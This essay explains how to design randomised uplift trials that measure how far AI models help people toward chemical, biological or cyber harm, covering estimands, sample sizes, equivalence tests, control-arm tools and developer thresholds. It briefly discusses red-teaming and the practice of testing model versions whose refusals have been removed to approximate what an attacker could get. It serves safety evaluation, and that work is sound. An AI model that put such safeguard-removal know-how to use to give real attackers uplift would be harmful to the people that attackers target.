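# Counterfactual baselines for measuring AI uplift when humans and models produce output together

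## What an uplift trial compares

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model changes what people can accomplish. Researchers give some participants access to the model, withhold it from the rest, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The design comes from medicine, and AI researchers adopted it because a model's own test scores are a poor guide to what people can do with it. Much of the interest comes from concern about misuse. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. Six studies dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven examined whether a model could help an attacker in a worst-case scenario. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

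The *operator* is the person or team using the model, and a *joint output* is a result to which both contributed. Working out what the model added to a harmful joint output requires comparing that output with what the same operator would have achieved without the model, using a stated set of other tools. This hypothetical result is the *counterfactual baseline*. *Uplift* is the difference or ratio between the result with the model and the counterfactual baseline, and it can be zero or negative. Developers have written the idea into their safety frameworks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI undertook to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats.

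### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians describe the comparison in terms of potential outcomes. For a given task, an operator has two potential results, Y(1) with the model and Y(0) without it, both defined before anyone decides whether to provide the model. The model's effect on that operator is the difference Y(1) − Y(0) or the ratio Y(1)/Y(0). Only one of the two results can be observed, because the operator does the task either with the model or without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

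Running the same operator twice on a problem, once with the model and once without, doesn't isolate the model's effect, because the operator knows more the second time. Comparing two runs is sound as long as the subject behaves the same from one minute to the next and the first run doesn't affect the second. Holland's example is turning a light switch on and off and watching the lamp.

Holland's alternative is to give up on the individual and estimate an average. The average of everyone's individual differences equals the difference between two averages:

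E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The two averages on the right can come from different people, so researchers give the model to one group, the *treatment arm*, and have another group, the *control arm*, work without it. The control arm's results estimate the counterfactual baseline.

The substitution works only if the two groups are alike at the start. If operators chose their own arm, the more skilled or motivated might pick the model, and they would have done better anyway. Random assignment prevents operators' characteristics from influencing which arm they enter. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) treats each operator's two potential results as fixed and only the assignment as random. Across all possible assignments, the errors cancel, so the difference between the arms' averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. The estimate from any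 single trial can still be wrong because chance made the arms unequal.

One operator's assignment must also not affect another operator's result. Uplift trials easily violate this condition. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, contrasts these trials with drug trials because people in the control arm may be able to open a commercial chatbot after hours, and participants who know each other may swap notes. With such *contamination*, the control arm no longer estimates performance without the model.

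Even a flawless trial cannot measure a model's effect on any one person, because researchers see each person's result either with the model or without it, but not both. Athey and Imbens imagine an experiment on ten people who are the entire population of interest. The researcher observes all ten but still cannot calculate the average effect exactly, for the same reason. Even a well-estimated average may not apply to a given person. If a model helps beginners and slows down experts, the average effect may be near zero and describe neither group. Holland noted that in such cases the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

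### The estimand, and what falls short of uplift

Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The uplift of this model" is therefore incomplete, like "the distance of Paris". A complete description specifies whose performance is measured, on what task, with which tools in each arm and on what scale. This specification defines the *estimand*, the quantity a study sets out to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, calls for researchers to fix the estimand before they collect data. Otherwise they can look at several effects afterwards and report whichever came out best.

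Some researchers use "baseline" for a participant's score before the trial began, which cannot replace a control arm because people improve with practice. Paskov and colleagues use it only for a reference point that lets readers compare studies or years. A counterfactual baseline is narrower than either. It is the result the same operator would get on the same task in the same period without the model.

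Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful material out of a model, provides no baseline for what people could do without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and that the reports rarely include what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. Suppose testers obtain accurate instructions for something dangerous. One operator might have found the same instructions in a library, or might be unable to carry them out, and in both cases the uplift is zero. Another might have lacked only those instructions. The transcript is identical in all these cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Red-teaming is still a good way to find holes in safeguards, but measuring uplift requires observing people working both with and without the model.

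Organisations use "uplift" in different senses, so their uplift figures may measure entirely different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares documents from 2024 and 2025. The research institute RAND counted any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, used the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and gave no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom used the term, and then only for changes between versions of a model, a comparison that involves no human operator.

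The word "uplift" also presumes improvement, so the same guidelines prefer "treatment effect", and Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer. There is a more basic disagreement about what the studies are for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that they should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, and that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for them. One of its reasons is that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. That premise is in tension with Paskov and colleagues' observation that uplift studies increasingly inform deployment decisions. Rich description helps to explain a result, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs an estimate of how large the effect is.

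### Thirty against fifty

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 200 operators with similar training and randomly assign 100 to each of two arms. One arm has a search engine, and the other has a search engine and the model. The estimand is the difference between the arms in the proportion of operators who finish a given task within a week. If 30 finish without the model and 50 finish with it, the estimated difference is 20 percentage points.

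Uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.67 (50/30). The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 7 to 33 points, using the standard calculation, which adds up each arm's variance divided by its size. The rest of the example treats both rates as exact.

The choice between difference and ratio affects how large a result looks. A rise from 1 operator in 100 to 5 in 100 is a difference of 4 percentage points but a ratio of 5. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio because it has no units and can be compared across tasks. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. But zero successes among 100 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so an infinite ratio may not mean the capability is new.

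The model accounts for 20 of the 50 successes, but this 40% is a proportion of successes and does not measure how much of the work the model did. The operators might do nearly everything themselves, with the model supplying a single step that 20 of them could not have found. Or the model might write every output from start to finish, including those of the 30 operators who could have succeeded alone. The result is 30 against 50 in both cases, though the model's share of the work is tiny in the first and almost total in the second.

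If the model produces nothing until someone instructs it, the same reasoning credits the operators with 100% of the work. Adding the model's 40% gives 140%, so these percentages cannot be shares of the work. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains why such sums are legitimate as long as nobody reads them as shares. In its example, a smoker who lives beside a polluted road develops lung cancer. Smoking and pollution can both be causes, so their probabilities of causation may add up to more than 1. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) makes explicit that dividing responsibility between the two factors takes an additional rule, even when the probability of each pattern of causation is known. The difficulty is worst under *interaction*, where the joint result is not the sum of what each contributor achieves alone.

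Nor does the trial identify which 20 of the 50 needed the model. Nobody watched any of those 50 attempt the task without it. Even the number 20 depends on an assumption. Operators come in four types, according to whether they would finish with the model and whether they would finish without it, and very different mixtures fit the same totals:

| Type of operator | If the model never causes a failure | If the model causes as many failures as the totals allow |
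|---|---|---|
| Finishes either way | 30 | 0 |
| Finishes only with the model | 20 | 50 |
| Finishes only without the model | 0 | 30 |
| Never finishes | 50 | 20 |

Both columns give 30 successes without the model and 50 with it. The right-hand column is extreme, but a milder version is plausible, since a confident wrong answer early on can make an operator fail who would have succeeded alone. So between 20 and all 50 of the successful operators in the treatment arm needed the model. Dawid and colleagues discuss the same problem using an aspirin trial in which 12% of headaches clear up without the drug and 30% with it. For a person who took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin was responsible lies between 60% and 100%, and the trial data cannot narrow it further. Here the corresponding range is 40% to 100%. The 40% is therefore the lowest probability, consistent with the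 trial, that a successful operator from the treatment arm needed the model.

### Access and use

Researchers can randomise who receives a model, but they cannot make people use it. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe an "availability trial" in which nobody in the control arm can take the treatment, while people in the treatment arm can choose whether to take it. The 20 points in the example are the effect of *access*, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect. It includes everyone who received the model and ignored it.

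Suppose 20 of the 100 operators in the treatment arm never opened the model. If access makes no difference to someone who never opens it, the whole gain of 20 successes comes from the other 80, so the effect of *use* among them is 20/80, or 25 percentage points.

Comparing the users with the whole control arm gives the wrong answer. If 48 of the 80 users finished (60%) and 2 of the 20 non-users did, the users appear to gain 30 points over the control arm's 30%. But the control arm also contains about 20 people who would have ignored the model, and they finish less often than the rest. Without those 20 and their 2 expected successes, the control arm has 28 successes among 80 people, or 35%, so the gain is 25 points. The extra 5 points came from differences between people who choose to use the model and people who don't.

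The effect of access is the relevant figure for decisions about releasing a model to the public, since some people will ignore it. If a determined operator will certainly use the model, the effect of use is a better estimate, though it applies to the kind of people who chose to use the model in the trial. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting both. Neither effect is a fixed property of the model. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone new to generative AI, and possibly much more for the same person after six months of learning to use it.

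### Two questions

An uplift trial estimates how much more harm is possible because the model exists. Someone examining a particular harmful output is likely to ask how much of it came from the model. The two questions sound alike, but a good answer to one can be nearly useless for the other.

Statisticians have long distinguished the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Dawid and Musio illustrate this with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to establish both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that the general claim could be considered only for the highest dose, and that the plaintiffs in the two test cases had not established the individual claim. Better trials alone would not have settled the individual claims. According to *Bounding Causes of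 Effects with Mediators* (2019), even the best possible evidence about a treatment's effects is generally not enough to identify the probability that the treatment caused a given outcome.

For a developer deciding on release, the 20-point difference is the right kind of evidence, although estimating total harm also requires estimates of how many people would try and how much harm each success would cause. An investigator would still need to establish whether this output would have been produced without the model, and how much of its content the model supplied. One answer doesn't settle the other, because an operator who would have finished without the model may still have handed in a text that the model wrote entirely.

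## Stating the claim, the threshold and the sample size in advance

A trial can inform a release decision only if its planners decide beforehand which result would change that decision. They must define the estimand by choosing the operators, the harmful outcome or a safe substitute for it, the stage of the work and the scale. They must also state the smallest effect that matters.

Planners can force themselves to make these choices early by writing the results sentence first. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template with slots for the population, the task, the kind of access, the effect and its interval, the comparison and the study period. Before the first participant arrives, planners can fill in everything except the numbers. The same guidelines call for a public registry entry containing the full protocol. For harmful tasks, Vaccaro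 and colleagues prefer a restricted registry run by national AI safety institutes, with independent reviewers checking the methods before data collection starts. The restricted registry suits this subject better because a detailed protocol may itself be sensitive.

### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is revising the document. The company was still applying it two weeks later, when *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

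For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, with tools and equipment attached, it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

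These wordings require three different studies. Testing the High level requires a trial with novices that estimates how much the model changes their success rate at something others have already done. Testing the expert clause of the Critical level requires specialists and a task that nobody has completed. The word "enable" also suggests that the specialists would have failed without the model, so the expected baseline is close to zero. The clause about unaided models involves no human operator, so there is no counterfactual baseline to estimate, and planners would measure the model's own success rate.

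The cybersecurity thresholds are harder to turn into a trial. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. That wording doesn't specify whose operations the model would scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", so planners know whom to recruit. The natural outcome to measure is how many operations a small team can run in a given time. A trial that recorded only whether one attempt succeeded would not show whether the model helped the team scale its operations.

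In the governance framework, Tier 1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical wording. Tier 2 concerns novices and known threats, and Tier 3 concerns experts and novel threats. A large gain for experts working on known threats fits neither of these upper tiers, so anyone studying that case has to set their own threshold.

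Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). The distinction affects both recruitment and scoring. A CB-1 trial would most naturally recruit people who lack knowledge that specialists already have, and graders could compare their work with an established procedure. A CB-2 trial would need operators able to do original research. Because no answer key exists for a weapon that nobody has made, graders would have to judge whether an unfamiliar design would work, and their disagreements would add noise to the result.

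None of these wordings specifies how large an effect must be in biology or chemistry. "Meaningful" has no number attached, and neither does "significantly help", which Vaccaro and colleagues quote from Anthropic's March 2025 policy. ("Significantly" cannot mean statistical significance there, because a large enough trial makes a trivial effect statistically significant.) OpenAI does give a number for AI research, where one sign of the Critical level is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. For biological and chemical threats, the planners must supply the figure, and they should get whoever will make the release decision to agree to it.

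### Operators, stages and proxy tasks

A definition of "novice" needs a lower and an upper limit on training. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which the biology participants had passed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science but had not completed a degree in the field. The nuclear group had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. Such limits let another team recruit the same kind of people. Trials with experts need equally concrete criteria, such as years of practice or a qualifying test, because "expert" can mean anyone from a new PhD to the head of a laboratory.

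A harmful project also has stages, from obtaining resources through production to deployment, and help at one stage may do little for the whole. Suppose a project has four independent stages and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all four is about 6%. If a model raises the chance at one stage by 40 points, to 90%, the chance of completing the project rises by only 5 points, to about 11%. For an expert who has a 90% chance at three stages and 50% at the fourth, the same help at the fourth stage raises the chance of completing the project from 36.5% to 65.6%, a gain of 29 points. A trial that tests one stage can therefore understate the danger from capable operators relative to novices, even if it measures that stage perfectly.

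Researchers can't ask participants to carry out the real harm, so they use safe stand-ins called *proxy tasks*. In the Amazon study, participants wrote plans for scenarios with at least 100 casualties, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Nobody carried out the plans, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' estimates of feasibility are projections. Such a trial can support only the claim that the model improved written plans. It doesn't test whether better plans lead to more completed attacks, which depends on how often attackers fail for reasons that a plan doesn't address.

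Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing proxies before relying on them. Researchers would describe each task by features such as complexity, required expertise and time horizon, and calculate how similar two tasks are. A proxy would have to predict results on similar tasks before researchers extended its findings to less similar ones. The pass mark still needs to be settled, because the main text calls for a proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on other tasks (a correlation of 0.5), while the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25 (about 6% of the variation). In the appendix's worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of passing, but the parameters are illustrative assumptions, and they would give a proxy with no similarity at all a 68% chance. Full validation would also require measuring uplift on the harmful task itself, which proxies are meant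 to avoid. For now the choice of proxy rests on expert judgement, and planners should record the reasons for it.

### Choosing the scale

Suppose a model raises the success rate of novices from 10% to 20% and that of experts from 40% to 80%. Whether it helped one group more than the other depends on the scale:

| Scale | Novices, 10% to 20% | Experts, 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 points | 40 points |
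| Ratio of success rates | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Ratio of odds (successes divided by failures) | 2.25 | 6 |

Both groups doubled their success rate, but the experts gained four times as many percentage points. The experts' failure rate fell by two thirds, and the novices' fell by about a ninth.

The difference is the most useful measure for a decision about total harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of additional successes. If 1,000 novices and 50 experts tried, the model would add 100 successes among the novices and 20 among the experts. The ratio is better for extending a result from one stage to a whole project. In the four-stage example above, the help multiplied the chance of success by 1.8 both at the stage and overall, for novices and experts alike. The ratio carries over this way only if the stages are independent and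 the model affects just one of them.

The ratio is unstable when the baseline is near zero and capped when the baseline is high. Near zero, it depends on whether one or two people happen to succeed. With 50 people in each arm and 5 successes in the treatment arm, the ratio is infinite if nobody in the control arm succeeds and 5 if one person does. The difference in success rates changes only from 10 percentage points to 8. The cap exists because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so with an expert baseline of 40% the ratio can be at most 2.5.

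Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of at least 5 as an example of a smallest effect, but that cap means no group with a baseline above 20% could reach it, however much the model helped. The ratio is also twice the highest in their own review of published studies, which was 2.5. A threshold in percentage points is safer when the operators are capable.

A subjective quality scale has no natural zero, which casts doubt on Vaccaro and colleagues' further argument that ratios stay comparable when the underlying measure is a score on such a scale. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 10 doubles the score. Relabeling the scale 0 to 9 turns the same improvement into a rise from 1 to 3, which triples it.

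### How many people

Two error rates determine the size of a trial. The *significance level* is the chance of declaring an effect when the model has none. *Power* is the chance of detecting an effect of a stated size when it is real. For a comparison of two success rates, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model. The value of a depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. The value of b depends on power and is 0.84 for 80% and 1.645 for 95%.

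For a rise from 10% to 20%, the two variances add up to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and dividing by the squared difference, 0.10², gives 25. At 80% power, (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84, so n is 7.84 × 25 = 196 per arm. At 95% power, n is 325. A common variant of the formula gives 199 and 329, so a study needs about 200 people per arm at 80% power and about 330 at 95%.

Detecting the experts' doubling, from 40% to 80%, takes about 23 people per arm at 80% power. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140. The sample size depends heavily on a baseline that nobody has measured yet, and a small pilot without the model is a cheap way to estimate it. If almost everyone fails in the pilot, an easier task or a graded score will be more informative than a very large trial.

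Many trials have far fewer participants than these figures. A trial the size of the median study Paskov and colleagues examined, split into two arms of 55, would detect the rise from 10% to 20% only about 31% of the time. Recruiting enough people is a large part of the difficulty. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable participants. Dividing them among four domains and three conditions left groups of 35 to 49.

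Studies that use graded scores need fewer people than studies that record only success or failure, because each score carries more information about the participant. For graded scores, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no earlier results exist. At the strict significance level it recommends, 0.005, detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 170 to 300 people per arm. It warns that testing whether two groups benefit differently takes about four times as many people as testing for the average effect. A team that wants to show that experts gain more than novices has to plan for the larger sample from the start.

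### Showing that uplift is small

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a model is harmless. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 6 of 50 with it. The 2-point difference is far from significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −10 to 14 points, so the data are compatible with a model that more than doubles the success rate.

To claim that uplift is small, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first set a margin, the largest effect they would still regard as unimportant. They then assume that the true effect lies outside the margin unless the data provide enough evidence against this. In the usual version, called two one-sided tests, researchers test separately whether the effect lies below the upper margin and above the lower one, each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the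 margin.

The trial above fails with a margin of 10 points either way, because its 90% interval reaches about 12 points. A trial eight times as large, with 40 successes of 400 against 48 of 400, has the same success rates and the same observed difference of 2 points, but it passes because its interval runs from about −2 to 6 points.

For a safety claim, only the upper limit on the model's effect matters, because a model that lowers attackers' success rate doesn't undermine the claim. If the true success rate is 10% in both arms, excluding a rise of 10 points takes about 110 people per arm for 80% power. Excluding a rise of 5 points takes about 450 per arm, because halving the margin quadruples the required sample.

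The margin is a judgement about harm that planners have to defend. With a baseline success rate of 1%, a margin of 10 percentage points would let through a model that raised success tenfold. With 1,000 attempts a year, a margin of 5 points accepts up to 50 additional successes a year. Vaccaro and colleagues require bounds that are relevant to policy and fixed in advance. Otherwise, a team could widen the margin until its model passed.

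Equivalence tests fit OpenAI's stated approach to its own decisions. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under that policy, an inconclusive trial leaves the safeguards in place, and a developer who wants to remove them has to show that uplift is small. An equivalence test at the 5% level limits the chance of clearing a model whose true uplift is at or beyond the margin, and low power leads to unnecessary safeguards. In an ordinary trial, the significance level limits false alarms instead, and low power leads to missed dangers.

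### Which error to guard against

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power at the usual significance level of 0.05, because they consider it worse to miss a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold than to raise a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, because early studies set precedents in a young field and researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. It allows a less strict level for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

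The two demands are compatible if enough people are available. For the rise from 10% to 20%, the numbers per arm are roughly:

| | Significance level 0.05 | Significance level 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power | 200 | 340 |
| 95% power | 330 | 500 |

A team that can recruit 500 people per arm can have 95% power at the stricter significance level. A team with 330 per arm has to choose between 95% power at the 5% level and about 79% power at the stricter one.

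The consequences of that choice depend on how common dangerous models are. Imagine trials of 1,000 models, of which 100 raise success from 10% to 20% and 900 have no effect. With 330 people per arm and a significance level of 0.05, the trials miss about 5 of the 100 dangerous models and wrongly report uplift for about 22 of the harmless ones. (The second figure is 2.5% of 900, because half of the false positives are results in which the model appears to reduce performance.) At the 0.005 level, they miss about 21 and wrongly report uplift for about 2. The looser level detects 16 more dangerous models but produces 20 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

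For a developer deciding whether to keep safeguards on a model, missing a real effect will nearly always do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to some refused requests and a further trial, and the developer can reverse the decision. The position of Vaccaro and colleagues suits that case. But in the example, about 19% of the positive findings are false at the 0.05 level, compared with about 3% at the 0.005 level. Someone who wants to write a finding into law or base a forecast on it has good reason to insist on 0.005 or on a replication. Part of the disagreement comes from scope, since *Principles and Guidelines* covers AI trials of every kind, and in many of them a missed effect would hurt nobody.

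The same trade-off appears when a trial has many outcomes. With ten independent outcomes tested at the 5% level, a useless model has a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of outcomes, so each of the ten is tested at 0.5%. In a trial with 200 people per arm, that cuts the power to detect our rise from 10% to 20% on any one outcome from 80% to about 50%. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommend reporting corrected and uncorrected results side by side. Planners can avoid most of the loss of power by naming one primary outcome in advance and testing it at the full 5% level. If any other outcome is significant only without correction, that is a reason to run a follow-up trial.

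## Choosing the tools the control arm may use

Even without an internet connection, people in a control arm have textbooks, software, colleagues and whatever they learned before the trial, some of it perhaps from a chatbot. Uplift is therefore always measured relative to the tools the control arm has, and changing those tools changes the measured uplift for the same model.

In the hypothetical trial described earlier, 30 of 100 operators finished with a search engine, and 50 of 100 finished with a search engine and the new model. Suppose the researchers add a third group of 100 with a search engine and a rival company's public model, and 45 finish. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over search alone and 5 points over search plus the rival model. Both figures are correct, the first for operators who have only used search and the second for those who already use the rival model.

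The tools allowed in the control arm vary widely between studies, according to the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed. Some studies limit the control arm to basic internet search or to tools without AI, while others provide human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed to studies of the coding assistant Copilot, whose users already had editors that completed their code. The interviewee added that people stop calling a tool AI once they are used to it, so even "no AI" needs a definition. The researchers approached 53 people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings may not carry over to trials run by developers.

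### Six possible baselines

| Tools in the control arm | Question | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | How much do people gain from AI as a whole? | Governments following the total effect of AI |
| Internet search | What does the model add to what anyone can look up? | Developers whose thresholds refer to public information |
| Tools of a fixed past date | How far have models moved people since then? | Anyone comparing models released years apart |
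| The best public model | What would releasing this model change today? | A developer deciding on a release |
| Open-weight models | What does the model add to tools that nobody can withdraw? | Governments deciding whether limits on other models would still reduce harm |
| A human expert | Can the model stand in for a specialist? | Analysts who study groups that lack one |

A ban on all AI is the hardest condition to enforce, and few people may be willing to work under it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, struggled to fill a no-AI condition in its trials of software developers. Those who accept may be out of practice. Operators who have relied on AI for two years may do worse without it than they did before they had it, in which case the trial overstates what AI has added.

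Internet search used to be a baseline without AI. Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results, so an "internet-only" control arm may be reading a model's answers throughout the trial. Planners can leave the summaries on, which compares the new model with what an ordinary person sees today, or turn them off, which comes closer to search as it was a few years ago. Either choice is defensible, but readers can't tell which one was made if the paper mentions only "internet access".

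If the control arm uses a rival's public model, planners have to decide how to handle refusals. OpenAI tests versions of its own models that almost never refuse on safety grounds, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. If the treatment arm uses such a version while the control arm's model still refuses, the difference in results reflects both a better model and weaker safeguards. Planners need to remove refusals from both models to compare the models alone, or leave both sets of safeguards in place to compare what the public can get.

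A rival model in the control arm also makes blinding possible. Participants can usually tell whether they have an AI model, and Paskov and colleagues report that people's expectations of AI can influence the results. If both arms use a model through the same interface, participants need not know which model they have.

An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and retrain it to stop refusing. The control arm should have the version that the operators of interest could realistically set up. For novices, that might be an ordinary app running the unmodified model. For a capable team, it should be a retrained model on good hardware, because using the unmodified one would overstate the new model's uplift.

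A control arm with access to an expert closely matches one of OpenAI's own examples, in which a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats by giving them information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts". If 60 of 100 operators finish the task with an expert to consult, 50 with the model and 30 with search, the model adds 20 points over search and the expert adds 30. The model's uplift over the expert is −10 points, but that isn't reassuring, because most people planning serious harm can't hire a willing specialist, and a specialist they approached might report them to the police. The trial's designers also have to set the expert's hours, since a model is available at any hour.

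Capable operators need their usual tools in every arm. Suppose specialists finish 40% of the time with their own software, databases and colleagues, 25% of the time with search alone, and 50% of the time with the model added to their usual tools. The model's uplift is 10 points. A control arm restricted to search would put the uplift at 25 points, but the extra 15 would measure the value of the software, databases and colleagues.

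### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

OpenAI still measures its High threshold for biology and chemistry against a fixed date, specifying "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI's (2026) governance framework, published on 28 May, described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to the Preparedness Framework on monitoring, alignment and security, but none to the 2021 date.

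The date falls before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but it does not quite exclude AI, because OpenAI had already opened GPT-3 to outside developers. The intention is clearer in the company's test for which risks to track, under which the harmful outcome must be out of reach with existing tools, "e.g., available as of 2021", and without frontier AI. The word "unlimited" implies a generous control arm with paid databases and good software, rather than only a search engine.

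Limiting the control arm to tools available on a fixed date keeps the baseline constant. If novices succeed 5% of the time with 2021 tools, a model that raises this to 15% has an uplift ratio of 3 whether it is released in 2025 or 2030, regardless of what competitors have released. Once one model crosses the threshold, any later model that helps novices as much also crosses it.

However, nobody can run a true 2021 control arm today. Researchers can block chatbots and turn off AI summaries, but participants can still read papers and web pages published since 2021, and they remember what they have learned since then. This newer knowledge raises the control arm's results and makes uplift look too small. Participants who have lost practice at working without AI do worse in the control arm, which makes uplift look too large. A trial can't easily separate these two effects.

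An earlier baseline date also makes the answer less useful for judging a single release. A model might show large uplift over 2021 tools while adding nothing to what ten other models already offer. Paskov and colleagues warn that comparisons with outdated baselines no longer reflect realistic conditions.

OpenAI's baselines vary in date. For AI research, it defines the High level by comparison with its own researchers' 2024 baseline, when they already had AI assistants. In the governance framework, OpenAI places a model in Tier 1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, without specifying a date. The Tier 1 baseline rises as search engines improve, while the Tier 2 baseline stays fixed at the tools of 2021. A model could add little to today's search but a great deal to the 2021 tools, and so fit both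 tiers' descriptions. Planners testing for Tier 2 should therefore not use ordinary present-day search as their only baseline.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Some people think only marginal risk should count. If a rival's public model already raises attackers' success from 30% to 45%, holding back a model that would raise it to 50% prevents only 5 points of the 20-point rise. Legitimate users also lose any benefit the new model would have given them.

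OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. Under the Preparedness Framework, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, because such a release could raise the baseline risk and limit what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. So in biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares a model with a 2021 baseline to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but other companies' releases can affect how strong those safeguards must be.

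The objection is that the reference point shifts in small steps and hides a large change in absolute capability. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose novices succeed at a harmful task 5% of the time before any release, and each of five successive models makes them 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before. Suppose also that a developer adds safeguards only if this ratio reaches 2.

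| Release | Success rate | Ratio to the previous release | Ratio to the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 11.0% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 14.3% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 18.6% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

No model comes near the threshold when compared with its predecessor. Yet the five steps together multiply the success rate by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, so 1,000 attempts a year produce about 186 successes instead of 50. The third release crosses the threshold when measured from the starting point.

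Small steps are also much harder to detect. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the first rise, from 5% to 6.5%, takes about 3,800 people per arm at 80% power, while detecting the whole rise, from 5% to 18.6%, takes about 85. A team that tested each model against the previous one with 100 people per arm could easily find no significant uplift five times in a row.

Defenders of the marginal view can correctly reply that the fifth developer cannot undo the first four releases. If those models stay public, withholding the fifth prevents only about 43 of the 136 additional successes. But the other four developers could each have made the same argument, and then nobody takes responsibility for the remaining 93. A rule that binds all five can prevent more than any one developer can alone. If all five measured from the starting point and their safeguards worked, the success rate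 would stop at about 8.5%.

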